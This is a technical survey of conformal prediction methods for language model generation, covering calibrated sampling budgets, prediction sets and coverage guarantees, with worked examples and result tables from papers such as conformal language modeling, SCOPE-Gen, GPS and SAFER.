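| Misses in 200 prompts | Observed miss rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.00004 |
| 8 | 4.0% | 0.001 |
| 12 | 6.0% | 0.032 |
| 13 | 6.5% | 0.057 |
| 15 | 7.5% | 0.143 |

With δ = 0.05 and 200 prompts, a single triple chosen in advance passes for a target miss rate of 10% only if it misses on at most 12 prompts, or 6%. The margin shrinks with more data, and with 3,000 prompts an observed rate of about 9% is enough.

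The binomial formula is exact when the miss rate equals α, because each prompt is either a miss or not. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a more general p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality. It equals exp(−2n(α − r)²) when the observed rate r is below α, and it also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of an answer that is wrong. The Hoeffding p-value is stricter in this example and would allow only two misses instead of 12.

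### An order for the tests

If the developers test 1,000 triples and keep every one with a p-value below 0.05, some bad triples will probably pass by luck. The chance of accepting at least one bad triple is the family-wise error rate, which must be at most δ. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests, so each triple needs a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. With a target of 10%, that allows at most five misses in 200 prompts, which few models would achieve.

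Fixed sequence testing avoids this penalty. The developers order the triples before looking at the test data, then test each in turn at the full level δ and stop at the first one that fails. A bad triple can pass only if the first bad triple in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ, however many triples follow it.

Suppose the first five triples produce 6, 8, 11, 15 and 12 misses in 200 prompts. The first three pass. The fourth has a p-value of 0.143, so testing stops there, and the fifth is never tested, even though its 12 misses would have passed. The order therefore matters a great deal, because if a poor triple comes first, the procedure stops before any triple passes.

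Pareto Testing finds the order from a separate portion of the calibration data. It estimates the miss rate and average set size for every triple, and removes any triple for which another is better on both. For example, it removes a triple that misses 9% of the time with seven answers per set if another misses 8% of the time with five. The remaining triples form the Pareto frontier, along which a lower miss rate always requires a larger set. The procedure sorts them by their estimated p-values, so that the triple most likely to pass comes first. It then tests them in order, moving from low miss rates and large sets towards higher miss rates and smaller sets, until one fails.

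Several triples may pass. Quach and colleagues choose the one with the lowest average value of

0.5 × (answers in the set) + 0.5 × (samples drawn after the first admissible one) / (all samples drawn).

In one news example, about hormone therapy for prostate cancer, the model's first summary was admissible. Its quality score was 0.51, below the SUM threshold of 1.02, so the program drew a second summary, which scored 0.91 but was inadmissible. The set has two answers and half of the samples were unnecessary, so with a weight of 0.5 on each measure, this example adds 1.25 to the total. Set size can be as large as 20, while the share of excess samples cannot exceed 1, so set size usually dominates the choice despite the equal weights.

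### The guarantee and its proof

This calibration gives the same 1 − δ form of guarantee that Ren and colleagues used for KnowNo:

P( P(the set contains an admissible answer | calibration data) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set. The inner probability is the coverage on new prompts, which here also averages over the model's random sampling. Two runs on the same prompt may therefore produce different sets, and one of them may not contain an acceptable answer.

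Kladny and colleagues show how to convert this guarantee into the ordinary conformal one, which has a single error rate. If coverage is at least 1 − α for a share 1 − δ of calibration sets and could be anything for the rest, the average error rate is at most α + δ − αδ, which is 14.5% for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the remaining calibration sets all give zero coverage.

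The proof first considers one fixed triple, for which the loop ends in a miss or a success on each calibration prompt. The prompts are independent draws from one distribution, and the program samples separately for each, so the outcomes are independent and have the same unknown miss probability r. The number of misses therefore follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and r, however the model works. If r is above α, small numbers of misses are less likely than under a binomial distribution with parameters n and α, so the p-value falls to δ or below with probability at most δ.

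Fixed sequence testing extends this guarantee from one triple to the whole list. With probability at least 1 − δ, every triple that passed has a miss rate of at most α. Because this holds for all of them together, the developers may reuse the calibration data to pick the most efficient one, or choose among them in any other way after seeing the results.

The proof does not use the model's internal probabilities, and its only requirement for Q, S and F is that the developers not fit them to the calibration data. The model affects the result only through r. If no triple passes, the procedure returns a null result instead of a set of thresholds. In principle, the method therefore works with any model that can be sampled, although MAX and SUM, as defined here, also need the model's probabilities.

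The proof depends on independent prompts from an unchanging distribution. Quach and colleagues explicitly exclude conversations with several turns, where each prompt depends on the one before. The sampling settings must also stay the same, because lowering the temperature after calibration changes r for every triple. Quach and colleagues sampled summaries at a temperature of 0.7 and other answers at a temperature of 1 (a higher temperature makes the samples more varied). The admission function, however, may be stricter in calibration than in use without weakening the guarantee.

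### Experiments on X-ray reports, summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a budget of K = 20 samples and δ = 0.05.

| Task and dataset | Model | An answer is admissible if | Examples for the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | An image encoder (ViT) with GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | the labelling program CheXbert gives it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report | 15,658 |
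| News summaries (CNN/DM) | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 | 7,490 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B, with 32 example questions in the prompt | it matches a reference answer exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation | 14,669 |

They ran 100 trials for each task. In each trial, they used 10% of the examples to find the Pareto frontier, 20% to run the sequence of tests, and the remaining 70% to measure the results.

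The average miss rate often matched the target and never exceeded it. For MAX, SUM and FIRST-K+REJECT, it was only slightly below the target, as the size of the calibration sets would suggest. For TriviaQA, 20% of the examples is about 2,900 questions, and with that many the binomial test at α = 0.1 accepts an observed miss rate of about 9%. Plain FIRST-K can adjust only the number of samples, which must be a whole number. In the toy case, six samples miss 12% of the time and seven miss 8%, so a 10% target requires seven samples and results in an 8% miss rate.

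An average miss rate below the target α is weaker evidence than the guarantee itself, which limits how often a calibration set leads to a miss rate above α. An average over 100 trials does not show how often this happened. Since the proof covers this point, the experiments are mainly a check on the implementation and on whether the assumptions hold for these data.

The X-ray data may violate one of those assumptions. The examples come from a pool of 19,658 images of 6,053 patients, or about three per patient. If the random splits ignored patient identity, many patients had images in both the calibration and test sets. Two images of the same patient are likely to be similarly difficult. The measured miss rate would then be a fair estimate for new images from the same group of patients, but a hospital that calibrates on some patients and uses the system on others has fewer independent examples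 than images.

The choice of set score mattered most for trivia questions, where the sets from MAX and SUM were less than half the size of those from FIRST-K, averaged over the achievable target error rates. Trivia answers are only a few words long, so many of the sampled answers are exact repeats, which MAX and SUM discard but FIRST-K keeps.

For X-ray reports and summaries, FIRST-K produced sets of competitive size at every achievable target. Longer texts rarely repeat word for word, and their probability may be a poor guide to whether they are right. In the prostate cancer example, the worse summary had the higher score. MAX still largely outperformed both SUM and FIRST-K on the number of excess samples. FIRST-K+REJECT had sets about as small as those of the likelihood-based scores, but it drew more samples than it needed because it removes duplicates from the set without using them to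 decide when to stop.

Excess samples use up the developer's computing time or money, while large sets take up the user's attention. For one article, about the wreck of a boat from the 2011 Japanese tsunami, the model produced its first admissible summary on the 19th draw. The program had discarded 11 of the 19 summaries as too similar to others, so the user would have had eight to read.

Quach and colleagues present most of these results as curves over many target rates. Kladny and colleagues later ran the method again and published figures for a single setting. They used the SUM score, 600 calibration examples and an overall error rate of 30%, converted from the two probabilities as above. Their trivia model was Llama-2 7B instead of LLaMA-13B. The figures are averages over 300 repetitions:

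| Task | Average set size | Calibrations in which no triple passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 2.0 | 0% |
| News summaries | 6.7 | 2.3% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 14.4 | 24% |

The number of candidates a user has to check depends on how often the model writes an admissible answer. Two candidate answers to a trivia question are easy to check. An X-ray report is admissible only if it matches all 14 labels, and a set of fourteen reports with a 30% chance that none is right would hardly help a doctor.

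All of the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-2 small was already four years old when the paper appeared. The set sizes and sample counts are a poor guide to current models, which would probably need far fewer samples for the trivia questions. Noorani and colleagues still used the method as a baseline in 2025. Other researchers have since calibrated different stopping rules, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites work on when to end a model's reasoning and when to reject an agent's sequence of actions.

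### Selecting correct sentences

Even when a set contains an admissible report, a reader can't tell which report it is, or which sentences in the others are true. Quach and colleagues therefore add a second guarantee, for individual sentences. A program splits every answer in the set into sentences, gives each a confidence score, and highlights those above a threshold γ. Learn Then Test calibrates γ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, all highlighted sentences are correct for at least a chosen share of inputs. Highlighting nothing would satisfy this guarantee, so the procedure picks the valid threshold that highlights the most sentences on average. Calibration uses all K samples instead of the final set, so developers can choose γ separately from the other thresholds, and both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. A sentence counts as correct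 if its ROUGE-L score against some sentence of the human reference is at least 0.4. For one X-ray, the program highlighted a sentence saying the heart's outline was normal and left out a less certain finding of scarring in the right lung. Separate classifiers scored sentences better than the model's own probabilities, which depend on the preceding text and can be too low for a true sentence that follows a false one. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) reports correctness guarantees of 80% to 90% on question answering and mathematical reasoning, while keeping most of the model's original output.

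## Cheaper calibration, and scores that need no access to model probabilities

Calibrating conformal language modeling takes many judgements. A judge who finds that a prompt's third answer is admissible still has to judge later ones, because some triples of thresholds would discard the third. The MAX and SUM scores also need the model's probabilities for its own answers, which aren't available for many commercial models. Later methods address one or both problems.

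### Pruning a pool of answers

Kladny and colleagues designed SCOPE-Gen (no relation to the *SCOPE* method for letter bias) for tasks where a doctor or another expert has to judge the answers. It builds a prediction set in stages, and each stage has a single threshold:

1. Generate a pool. The program samples answers until a running score passes the threshold. The score can be the number of samples, or the summed quality of the answers plus a term that grows with the number of samples.
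2. Remove near-duplicates. The program keeps one answer at random, then repeatedly adds the answer least similar to those it has kept. It stops when even that answer is too similar to one of them.
3. Remove poor answers. The program takes the remaining answers from best to worst and stops when the quality falls below the threshold.

The final set contains an admissible answer only if the pool had one and both filters kept one. Its probability is therefore a product:

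P(final set has one) = P(pool has one) × P(stage 2 keeps one | pool has one) × P(stage 3 keeps one | stage 2 kept one).

Split conformal prediction can calibrate each factor separately, using a different part of the calibration set for each. For a target error rate of 30%, the main experiments required the pool to contain an admissible answer for 75.2% of prompts. Each of the two filters then had to keep an admissible answer in 96.5% of the cases that reached it. The overall success rate is then 0.752 × 0.965 × 0.965, or about 70%.

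Calibrating each stage separately requires fewer judgements because each calibration depends only on the position of the first admissible answer. For the pool, the judge reads the answers in the order the model wrote them and stops at the first admissible one. For a filter, the program builds pools with the thresholds it has already calibrated and sorts the answers in the order the filter would keep them. Suppose the quality filter ranks five X-ray reports, and the first is inadmissible but the second is admissible. The judge reads two reports, and the program records the quality of the second. Any threshold at or below that value keeps an admissible report, so the judge does not need to read the other three. If none of the five is admissible, the program leaves the example out of the filter's calibration, because the filter's error rate covers only pools that contained an admissible answer.

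The table uses the same setting as the set sizes reported earlier for conformal language modeling, with 600 calibration prompts, a 30% error rate and a budget of 20. "Pool only" is SCOPE-Gen without its filters.

| Task | Judgements per prompt: conformal language modeling / SCOPE-Gen / pool only | Set size: conformal language modeling / SCOPE-Gen / pool only |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 20.0 / 4.2 / 6.5 | 14.4 / 7.4 / 6.0 |
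| News summaries | 20.0 / 3.5 / 5.5 | 6.7 / 3.7 / 3.3 |
| Trivia questions | 6.6 / 2.9 / 3.6 | 2.0 / 1.2 / 2.1 |

For X-ray reports, SCOPE-Gen reduces the total number of judgements from 12,000 to about 2,500. At one minute per report, a radiologist would spend 42 hours instead of 200. Conformal language modeling cannot achieve the same saving simply by generating fewer answers. When Kladny and colleagues limited it to ten answers per prompt, 82% of the X-ray calibrations produced no valid thresholds.

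Most of the reduction comes from stopping at the first admissible answer, which alone lowers the X-ray figure from 20 to 6.5. The filters lower it further to 4.2, probably because the pools that the judge sees during filter calibration are smaller than the full budget. But the sets for X-ray reports and summaries were larger with the filters than without them, and 20% of the X-ray calibrations with filters failed, compared with none for the pool alone. With filters, the pool has to succeed on 75% of prompts instead of 70%, and each threshold is set using less data.

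The comparison of set sizes is somewhat unfair to conformal language modeling, because the pessimistic conversion of its guarantee into a single error rate generally gave it more coverage than requested, which takes larger sets. This hardly affects the saving in judgements. However, programs did all the judging in these experiments, and there is still no test with human experts. The X-ray task, which gave 14.4 reports per set, was also easier than the original one. Because few reports matched the radiologist's on all 14 labels, a report passed if its labels agreed well enough (an F1 score above 0.6).

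### Predicting how many samples a prompt needs

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), a method that sets the number of samples before the model generates any. Let K be the number of samples needed to get the first admissible answer. A set of samples contains an admissible answer exactly when it has at least K members, so drawing as many samples as an upper bound on K that holds with probability 1 − α gives the required coverage.

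A small predictor first estimates, from the prompt alone, the probability f(x) that one sample is admissible. The formula from the toy case of conformal language modeling then turns this into an estimated number of samples:

m(x) = ⌈log α / log(1 − f(x))⌉.

The predictor may be wrong, so calibration adds a correction. Each calibration prompt gets the score max(0, K − m(x)), the number of samples by which the estimate fell short. The correction c is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, as in the standard recipe, and a new prompt gets m(x) + c samples.

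Here is an example with five calibration prompts, a budget of ten samples and a target error rate of one third:

| Prompt | Predicted chance per sample, f(x) | Estimate, m(x) | First admissible answer, K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | none in 10, recorded as 11 | 6 |

The position is 6 × 2/3 = 4, and the fourth smallest score is 3. A new prompt with f(x) = 0.5 gets 2 + 3 = 5 samples, and one with f(x) = 0.2 gets 5 + 3 = 8. A prompt with f(x) = 0.1 would need 11 + 3 = 14, which is over the budget, so the system abstains.

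Prompt 5 yielded no admissible answer within the budget of ten samples, so GPS records its count as 11, the budget plus one. The true count could be 11 or 500, but the difference doesn't affect whether the set misses. If the rule requires ten samples or fewer, the set misses. If it requires more than ten, the system abstains, which formally means returning every possible text, so it never counts as a miss.

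If the target error rate falls to 20%, the estimates for the five prompts rise to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8. The correction is now the largest score, which is again 3. A new prompt with f(x) = 0.5 gets 6 samples, but one with f(x) = 0.2 would need 11, so the system abstains on it.

A useless predictor might estimate one sample for every prompt. The scores would then be 0, 0, 4, 6 and 10. At an error rate of one third, every new prompt gets seven samples, however easy it is. At 20%, every prompt would need 11 samples, so the system always abstains. The coverage guarantee still holds, because the counting argument behind it works for any predictor. It also holds when a score rates answers instead of prompts, but a poor score gives many right answers the same values as wrong ones. A threshold loose enough to admit the required share of right answers then admits many wrong ones too.

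Shahrokhi and colleagues tested this with a good and a weak predictor. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o-mini found a correct answer within 25 samples for about 85% of the problems. The weak predictor was a linear regression on the log-probability of the prompt. The good one was a neural network that took as input the internal activations of Phi-2, a small open model, as it processed the prompt. Neither used GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for its own answers. The table shows how often each method abstained, followed by the average number of samples when it did not. Conformal language modeling abstains when no set of thresholds passes the tests, so in any one trial it abstains on all problems or none.

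| Target error rate | GPS, good predictor | GPS, weak predictor | Conformal language modeling (FIRST-K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% / 21.3 | 100% / – | 100% / – |
| 15% | 16% / 18.6 | 100% / – | 100% / – |
| 20% | 7% / 15.0 | 97% / 24.7 | 90% / 23.7 |
| 25% | 3% / 10.9 | 0% / 14.9 | 1% / 14.8 |
| 30% | 1% / 8.1 | 0% / 8.8 | 0% / 8.5 |

(The paper's appendix lists more answers per set than samples drawn, which is impossible, so the two column labels are probably swapped. The figures here treat the larger number as the samples.)

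Both versions of GPS met every target, with abstentions counted as covered. The version with the weak predictor needed more samples and abstained more often. At a target of 10%, GPS with the good predictor abstained on 29% of the problems and missed on 7%, so about one in ten of the sets it returned contained no correct answer.

GPS is well suited to tasks with an automatic checker, such as mathematics or programming. It fixes the number of samples in advance, so the model can write them all in parallel, but the program can't stop early when the first answer looks good. Training the predictor also requires a separate set of prompts with many judged answers each. For MATH this set had 2,500 problems, far too many for human experts to judge. On the programming benchmark MBPP, with only 150 training examples, the neural network lost its advantage.

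### Scores from how often an answer recurs

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes current state-of-the-art models as all black-box, meaning that outsiders cannot inspect their internals. Some interfaces still return token probabilities, but others return only text. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) developed a nonconformity score for models with text-only interfaces in *API Is Enough*.

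The obvious substitute for an answer's probability is its frequency among repeated samples. An accurate estimate is expensive, since it can take 9,604 samples to find a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, so a rough estimate from 20 or 30 samples may be enough. The difficulty is that rough frequencies often tie. With ten samples, an answer's frequency can take only ten values, and the threshold must keep or drop all the answers that share a value. Su and colleagues therefore add two terms to break the ties:

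N(x, y) = −F(y) + λ₁ × H(x) − λ₂ × S(y).

F(y) is the share of the m samples that give answer y. H(x) is the normalised entropy of the samples, a measure of how scattered they are:

H(x) = −Σ F(y) log F(y) / log m,

where the sum runs over the distinct answers. It is 0 if all samples agree and 1 if all differ. S(y) is the similarity between y and the most frequent answer, measured as the cosine of the angle between numerical representations of the two texts. The most frequent answer itself gets no similarity term. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ come from a separate validation set.

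Suppose that 6 of 20 samples give a certain answer, so F is 0.30. If the other 14 samples are all different, H is 0.82. If those 14 all give the same rival answer, H is 0.20. With λ₁ = 0.5 and similarity left out, the scores are 0.11 and −0.20. The answer counts as a better fit in the second case, even though the rival answer is more common there. The entropy term is meant to separate questions that the model can answer from those it can't, so its effect can look odd on a single question. When Su and colleagues sampled answers to 2,000 trivia questions, the model most often failed to produce the right answer at all on those with high entropy.

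Calibration follows the standard procedure, using the score of each question's reference answer. If that answer is not among the samples, its score is infinite. For a new question, the prediction set consists of the sampled answers that score at or below the threshold. In one test on trivia questions at a 20% error rate, adding the extra terms to frequency reduced the average set size from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27.

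The main comparison used Llama-2-13B, an open model that does reveal its probabilities, so the researchers could run both kinds of score on it. All methods came close to their target coverage. The table gives average set sizes:

| Questions | Target error rate | Split conformal with model probabilities | Conformal language modeling | Frequency-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | 2.25 | 2.29 | 2.19 |
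| TriviaQA | 30% | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| WebQuestions | 35% | 4.61 | 4.54 | 5.33 |
| WebQuestions | 40% | 3.01 | 2.86 | 2.68 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.06 |

The frequency-based score mostly gives smaller sets, but its advantage on TriviaQA at a 20% error rate is only 3%. On WebQuestions (questions that people typed into a search engine), it does clearly worse at the lowest error rate. Unlike the plain probability score, it also has two weights tuned for the task, so tuning may explain some of the gain. Su and colleagues also applied the score to multiple-choice questions in 16 school and professional subjects, and it was best or tied for best in 12. They did not test it on proprietary models because doing so would have cost too much.

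### Token probabilities against repeated sampling

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) presents the two kinds of score as alternatives: an answer's negative log-likelihood where probabilities are available, and its frequency and similarity to the most common sample where they are not. Probabilities have shown at most a small advantage in the evidence so far, even though they come directly from the model and have no sampling noise.

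Kladny and colleagues ran the pool-only version of SCOPE-Gen with different running scores on the same data, which makes the comparison fairly clean. One score only counted the samples, and another also included answer quality, based on the model's probabilities. At a 30% error rate, using the probabilities reduced the average set from 2.11 to 2.05 answers for trivia questions, from 6.7 to 6.0 for X-ray reports and from 3.9 to 3.3 for summaries. Even these gains may come more from breaking ties than from information about correctness. Counts are whole numbers, so many prompts share a score, and any extra term that varies between prompts allows a finer threshold.

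Ashby, Nguyen and Luo compare the two approaches on a larger scale in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of 106 studies up to early 2026 that analyses the performance of 30 methods. They expected methods without access to logits (the raw numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities) to have larger coverage errors and larger sets. Instead, these methods tended to do better on both measures, particularly when the answers were open-ended. They suggest that agreement among samples may reflect correct meaning more directly than badly calibrated token probabilities do. The manuscript is marked as submitted to a journal, so it may not have passed peer review.

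The finding on coverage is hard to attribute to the scores. When the conformal assumptions hold and no scores tie, good and bad scores both give average coverage in the same range just above the target. A systematic difference in coverage error therefore suggests another cause, such as ties, small calibration sets, or test questions that differ from the calibration questions. Set size does depend on the score, but also on the model. Su and colleagues got smaller sets from Llama-2-13B than from Llama-2-7B with the same score. If the studies without logits used stronger models on average, their sets would be smaller whatever score they used. The review is therefore reasonable evidence that lacking access to model probabilities is not a major obstacle, but weaker evidence that sampling-based scores are better.

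Sampling-based scores also require computation that set sizes don't show. Su and colleagues draw the same number of samples for every question, including the easy ones, whereas conformal language modeling can stop after one or two. Frequency is informative only if answers repeat. Twenty X-ray reports will probably all differ in wording, in which case every report has a frequency of 0.05 and every prompt has an entropy of 1. No answer is then most frequent, so the others can't be compared with it, and the score can't rank the reports unless the program first groups reports with the same meaning.

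## The lowest error rate that a limited number of samples allows

Let S be the set of all K answers that a model writes for a prompt, and C any prediction set chosen from them. C misses whenever S does, so

P(C contains no admissible answer) ≥ P(S contains no admissible answer).

The event on the right is sampling failure, and its probability is the error floor for the budget K. The floor depends on the model, the prompts, the sampling settings and the admission function. A better score can make the sets smaller but can't lower the floor.

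### How the floor changes with the budget

Suppose that for 85% of a kitchen planner's instructions, each sample has a 0.3 chance of being admissible. The other 15% involve an appliance that the model doesn't know, and for these the chance is zero. The miss rate of all K samples together is then

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.7ᴷ.

The average chance per sample is 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255. The last column of the table shows what the miss rate would be if every instruction had this average chance.

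| Samples (K) | Miss rate | Miss rate if all instructions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 0.442 | 0.413 |
| 7 | 0.220 | 0.127 |
| 13 | 0.158 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.151 | 0.003 |

With 20 samples, the failure rate is 15.1% of instructions, compared with the 0.3% that a developer who knows only the average would expect. Meeting a target error rate of 16% takes 13 samples, but no number of samples can meet a target of 10%, because the miss rate never drops below 15%.

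When samples are limited, a very small chance of drawing an admissible answer has nearly the same effect as a chance of zero. If the chance is one in a thousand, 20 samples include an admissible answer only 2% of the time, and it takes 693 samples to reach a 50% chance of including one. A language model gives almost every text some probability, but many experiments use top-p sampling, in which the program draws each token only from the most probable ones, for example those that together make up 90% of the probability. An answer that needs a token outside that group then has a probability of exactly zero.

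In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured sampling failure on 8,000 trivia questions using two sizes of the open model Llama 3.1. A classifier judged whether an answer agreed in meaning with the reference answer.

| Samples | Failure rate, 8 billion parameters | Failure rate, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 4.5% |

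If all questions were equally hard for the smaller model, its failure rate would fall from 17.8% with five samples to 0.178⁴, or 0.1%, with 20. The measured rate is about a hundred times higher, so the failures must be concentrated on a minority of questions, as in the kitchen example. But the failure rate doesn't level off as sharply as in that example. Going from 15 samples to 20 still lowered it by more than a percentage point, so for some questions each sample has a small but not negligible chance of being acceptable. With a more lenient judge, the smaller model's failure rate at 20 samples was only 2.4%.

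### Null results in conformal language modeling

According to Quach and colleagues, the achievable target error rates in conformal language modeling range from the error rate of a single sample down to that of all K samples in the budget. For the kitchen planner with K = 20, that is from 74.5% down to 15.1%. If the target is above this range, the program can return the first answer. If the target is below it, every triple of thresholds misses too often, so with probability at least 1 − δ none passes the hypothesis tests and the procedure returns a null result.

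A developer who gets a null result with an ordinary classifier can still return every possible label, which always includes the correct one. This isn't possible with free text, so a null result means declining the task.

The lowest target that passes in practice is higher than the floor, because the tests require a margin for chance. With 200 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05, a target of 20% passes only with 30 or fewer misses. The most generous setting, which returns all 20 samples, misses on about 30 prompts on average for the kitchen planner. Nearly half the calibration sets would give a null result, even though the floor is almost five points below the target. With 3,000 prompts, the margin shrinks to about one point, and the same target passes almost every time.

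Quach and colleagues stress that an unreachable target limits the application of their algorithm, not its validity. This is logically sound but of little use to someone who needs an answer. A null result also doesn't show why the algorithm failed. The cause might be a small budget, a weak model, too few calibration prompts or a poor order of tests. Quach and colleagues recommend using separate development data to choose the budget, taking into account how many samples one is willing to draw in the worst case. Measuring the failure rate at that budget also shows whether the target is feasible.

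### The minimum risk level

Li, Hu and colleagues build this check into the method itself in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*. They draw K samples for each of n calibration prompts and compute

minimum risk level = (prompts with no admissible sample) / (n + 1).

They then give each sampled answer a reliability score, which combines the model's uncertainty about the answer's tokens, its similarity to the other samples, and the number of samples with the same meaning. The prediction set contains the answers above a threshold. Calibration lowers this threshold, which lets in more answers, until

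(prompts whose set misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for every target α at or above the minimum risk level, but it sets that level slightly too low. Suppose 12 of 100 calibration prompts have no admissible sample. The minimum risk level is then 12/101, or 0.119. But even a set that keeps every sample misses on those 12 prompts, so the calibration rule cannot be satisfied below 13/101, or 0.129. For a target of 0.125, the theorem guarantees coverage, but no threshold provides it. The added 1 accounts for the new prompt, which may itself be a miss. The derivation includes it, but the final formula for the minimum risk level omits it. With the 2,000 calibration examples in the experiments, the discrepancy is 0.0005, too small to show up in the results.

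Chance variation between calibration sets matters more. If the true failure rate is 15%, about a quarter of calibration sets with 100 prompts contain 12 failures or fewer. A developer with one of these sets can ask for an error rate of 13% and find a threshold that satisfies the rule, but the system will miss on at least 15% of new prompts. The guarantee still holds on average across calibration sets, because the other three quarters yield no threshold, and a system that returns nothing counts as making no errors.

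The experiments covered six datasets (trivia, questions about a passage, science, finance and two sets of medical questions) with 4,000 examples each. Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote 20 answers per question, and the results are averages over 100 random splits into calibration and test data. When the target risk was below the minimum risk level, coverage typically fell short, which no selection among the samples could have avoided. When the target risk was above the minimum, coverage matched or exceeded the required level, which mainly confirms that the implementation works. Changing the components of the reliability score altered the size of the sets but hardly affected coverage, as the theory predicts.

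Larger budgets lowered the minimum risk level on all the datasets, with diminishing returns. Li and colleagues also found that, in most cases, the samples contained an admissible answer more often than the model's single most likely answer was right. They argue that a prediction set is therefore better than a single answer, and that the comparison is fair because a user can always take the most reliable answer in the set. But that answer may be right much less often than the set contains an admissible one, and to benefit from the rest of the set, someone has to recognise the right answer in it.

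### Calibrating the budget before the filter

A developer who calibrates only once needs protection against a lucky calibration set. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, provide it for the sampling budget by using an upper confidence bound instead of the observed failure rate. Their method, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, has the following steps:

1. Set a cap M on the number of samples. Draw M samples for each calibration prompt and mark the admissible ones.
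2. For each budget s from 1 to M, count the prompts with no admissible answer among the first s samples. From this count, compute the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest true failure rate that would still produce so few failures with probability δ.
3. Choose the smallest budget whose bound is at most α. If even the bound for M is above α, abstain.
4. Take the calibration prompts that have an admissible answer within the chosen budget. Use them to set a limit on the uncertainty of an answer, so that filtering removes every admissible answer for at most a share β of such prompts.
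5. For a new prompt, draw the chosen number of samples and remove those above the limit.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is at most α exactly when the binomial p-value from conformal language modeling is at most δ. The bound is valid for a budget fixed in advance, but SAFER picks the budget after looking at the data. This is safe because an extra sample can never turn a success into a failure, so the choice gives the same result as fixed sequence testing, which tests the budgets from M downwards and stops at the first one that fails the test.

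A new prompt can go wrong at either stage, but the filter can only do damage if sampling has succeeded. The total error rate is therefore at most

α + (1 − α) × β = α + β − αβ.

With a 5% error rate at each stage, the overall error rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, or 9.75%. Equivalently, multiplying the two success rates, as SCOPE-Gen does, gives an overall success rate of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or 90.25%.

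How a developer should divide a total error rate depends on the floor. Suppose the kitchen planner may miss on 20% of instructions overall. Eight samples already miss on 19.9%, so the filter can remove almost nothing. With 13 samples, sampling misses on 15.8%, and the filter may then lose the admissible answer in 5% of the remaining cases. With 20 samples it may lose 5.8%. Extra samples thus give the filter more room, but only a little once the miss rate is near the floor. (These figures ignore the margin that calibration needs.)

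Wang and colleagues tested SAFER on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the bound on the total error rate and the range of average error rates across the models. TriviaQA questions come without supporting text, while CoQA questions refer to a passage that the model can read.

| Dataset | α (sampling) | β (filter) | Bound on total error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
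| TriviaQA | 5% | 5% | 9.75% | 7.7–8.9% |
| TriviaQA | 5% | 20% | 24% | 22.1–23.2% |
| TriviaQA | 5% | 40% | 43% | 41.0–42.3% |
| CoQA | 25% | 5% | 28.75% | 23.5–27.6% |
| CoQA | 25% | 20% | 40% | 35.5–39.1% |

All the average errors are below their bounds, but Wang and colleagues also claim that the bound holds for at least 95% of calibration sets. With the error level set to 5% at each stage, OpenChat-3.5 had an average error of 8.9% on TriviaQA, with a spread of 1.3 points. If that spread is a standard deviation over random splits, about a quarter of the splits exceeded the 9.75% bound. Part of the variation comes from the limited size of the test sets. But the filter's calibration controls its error only on average over calibration sets, so it can't support a claim about 95% of them. The combined guarantee is therefore safer to read as an average too.

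Filtering with an allowance of β = 10% reduced the average set size from 7.9 answers to 5.5 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

When SAFER abstains, it does so for the whole task. With a sampling target of 10% for the kitchen planner, it would return nothing for any instruction, even the 85% for which seven samples would be enough. Shahrokhi and colleagues' method instead abstains on individual prompts that it predicts to be hard.

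### Guarantees that assume a correct sample

In step 4, SAFER discards the calibration prompts for which sampling failed. This is harmless because α already accounts for those failures. Hu and colleagues name three earlier methods that made the same restriction without a separate bound on sampling failure. ConU (2024) and TRON (2025) assume that every set of samples contains an admissible answer, and a 2024 method by Kaur and colleagues drops the calibration prompts whose samples contain none.

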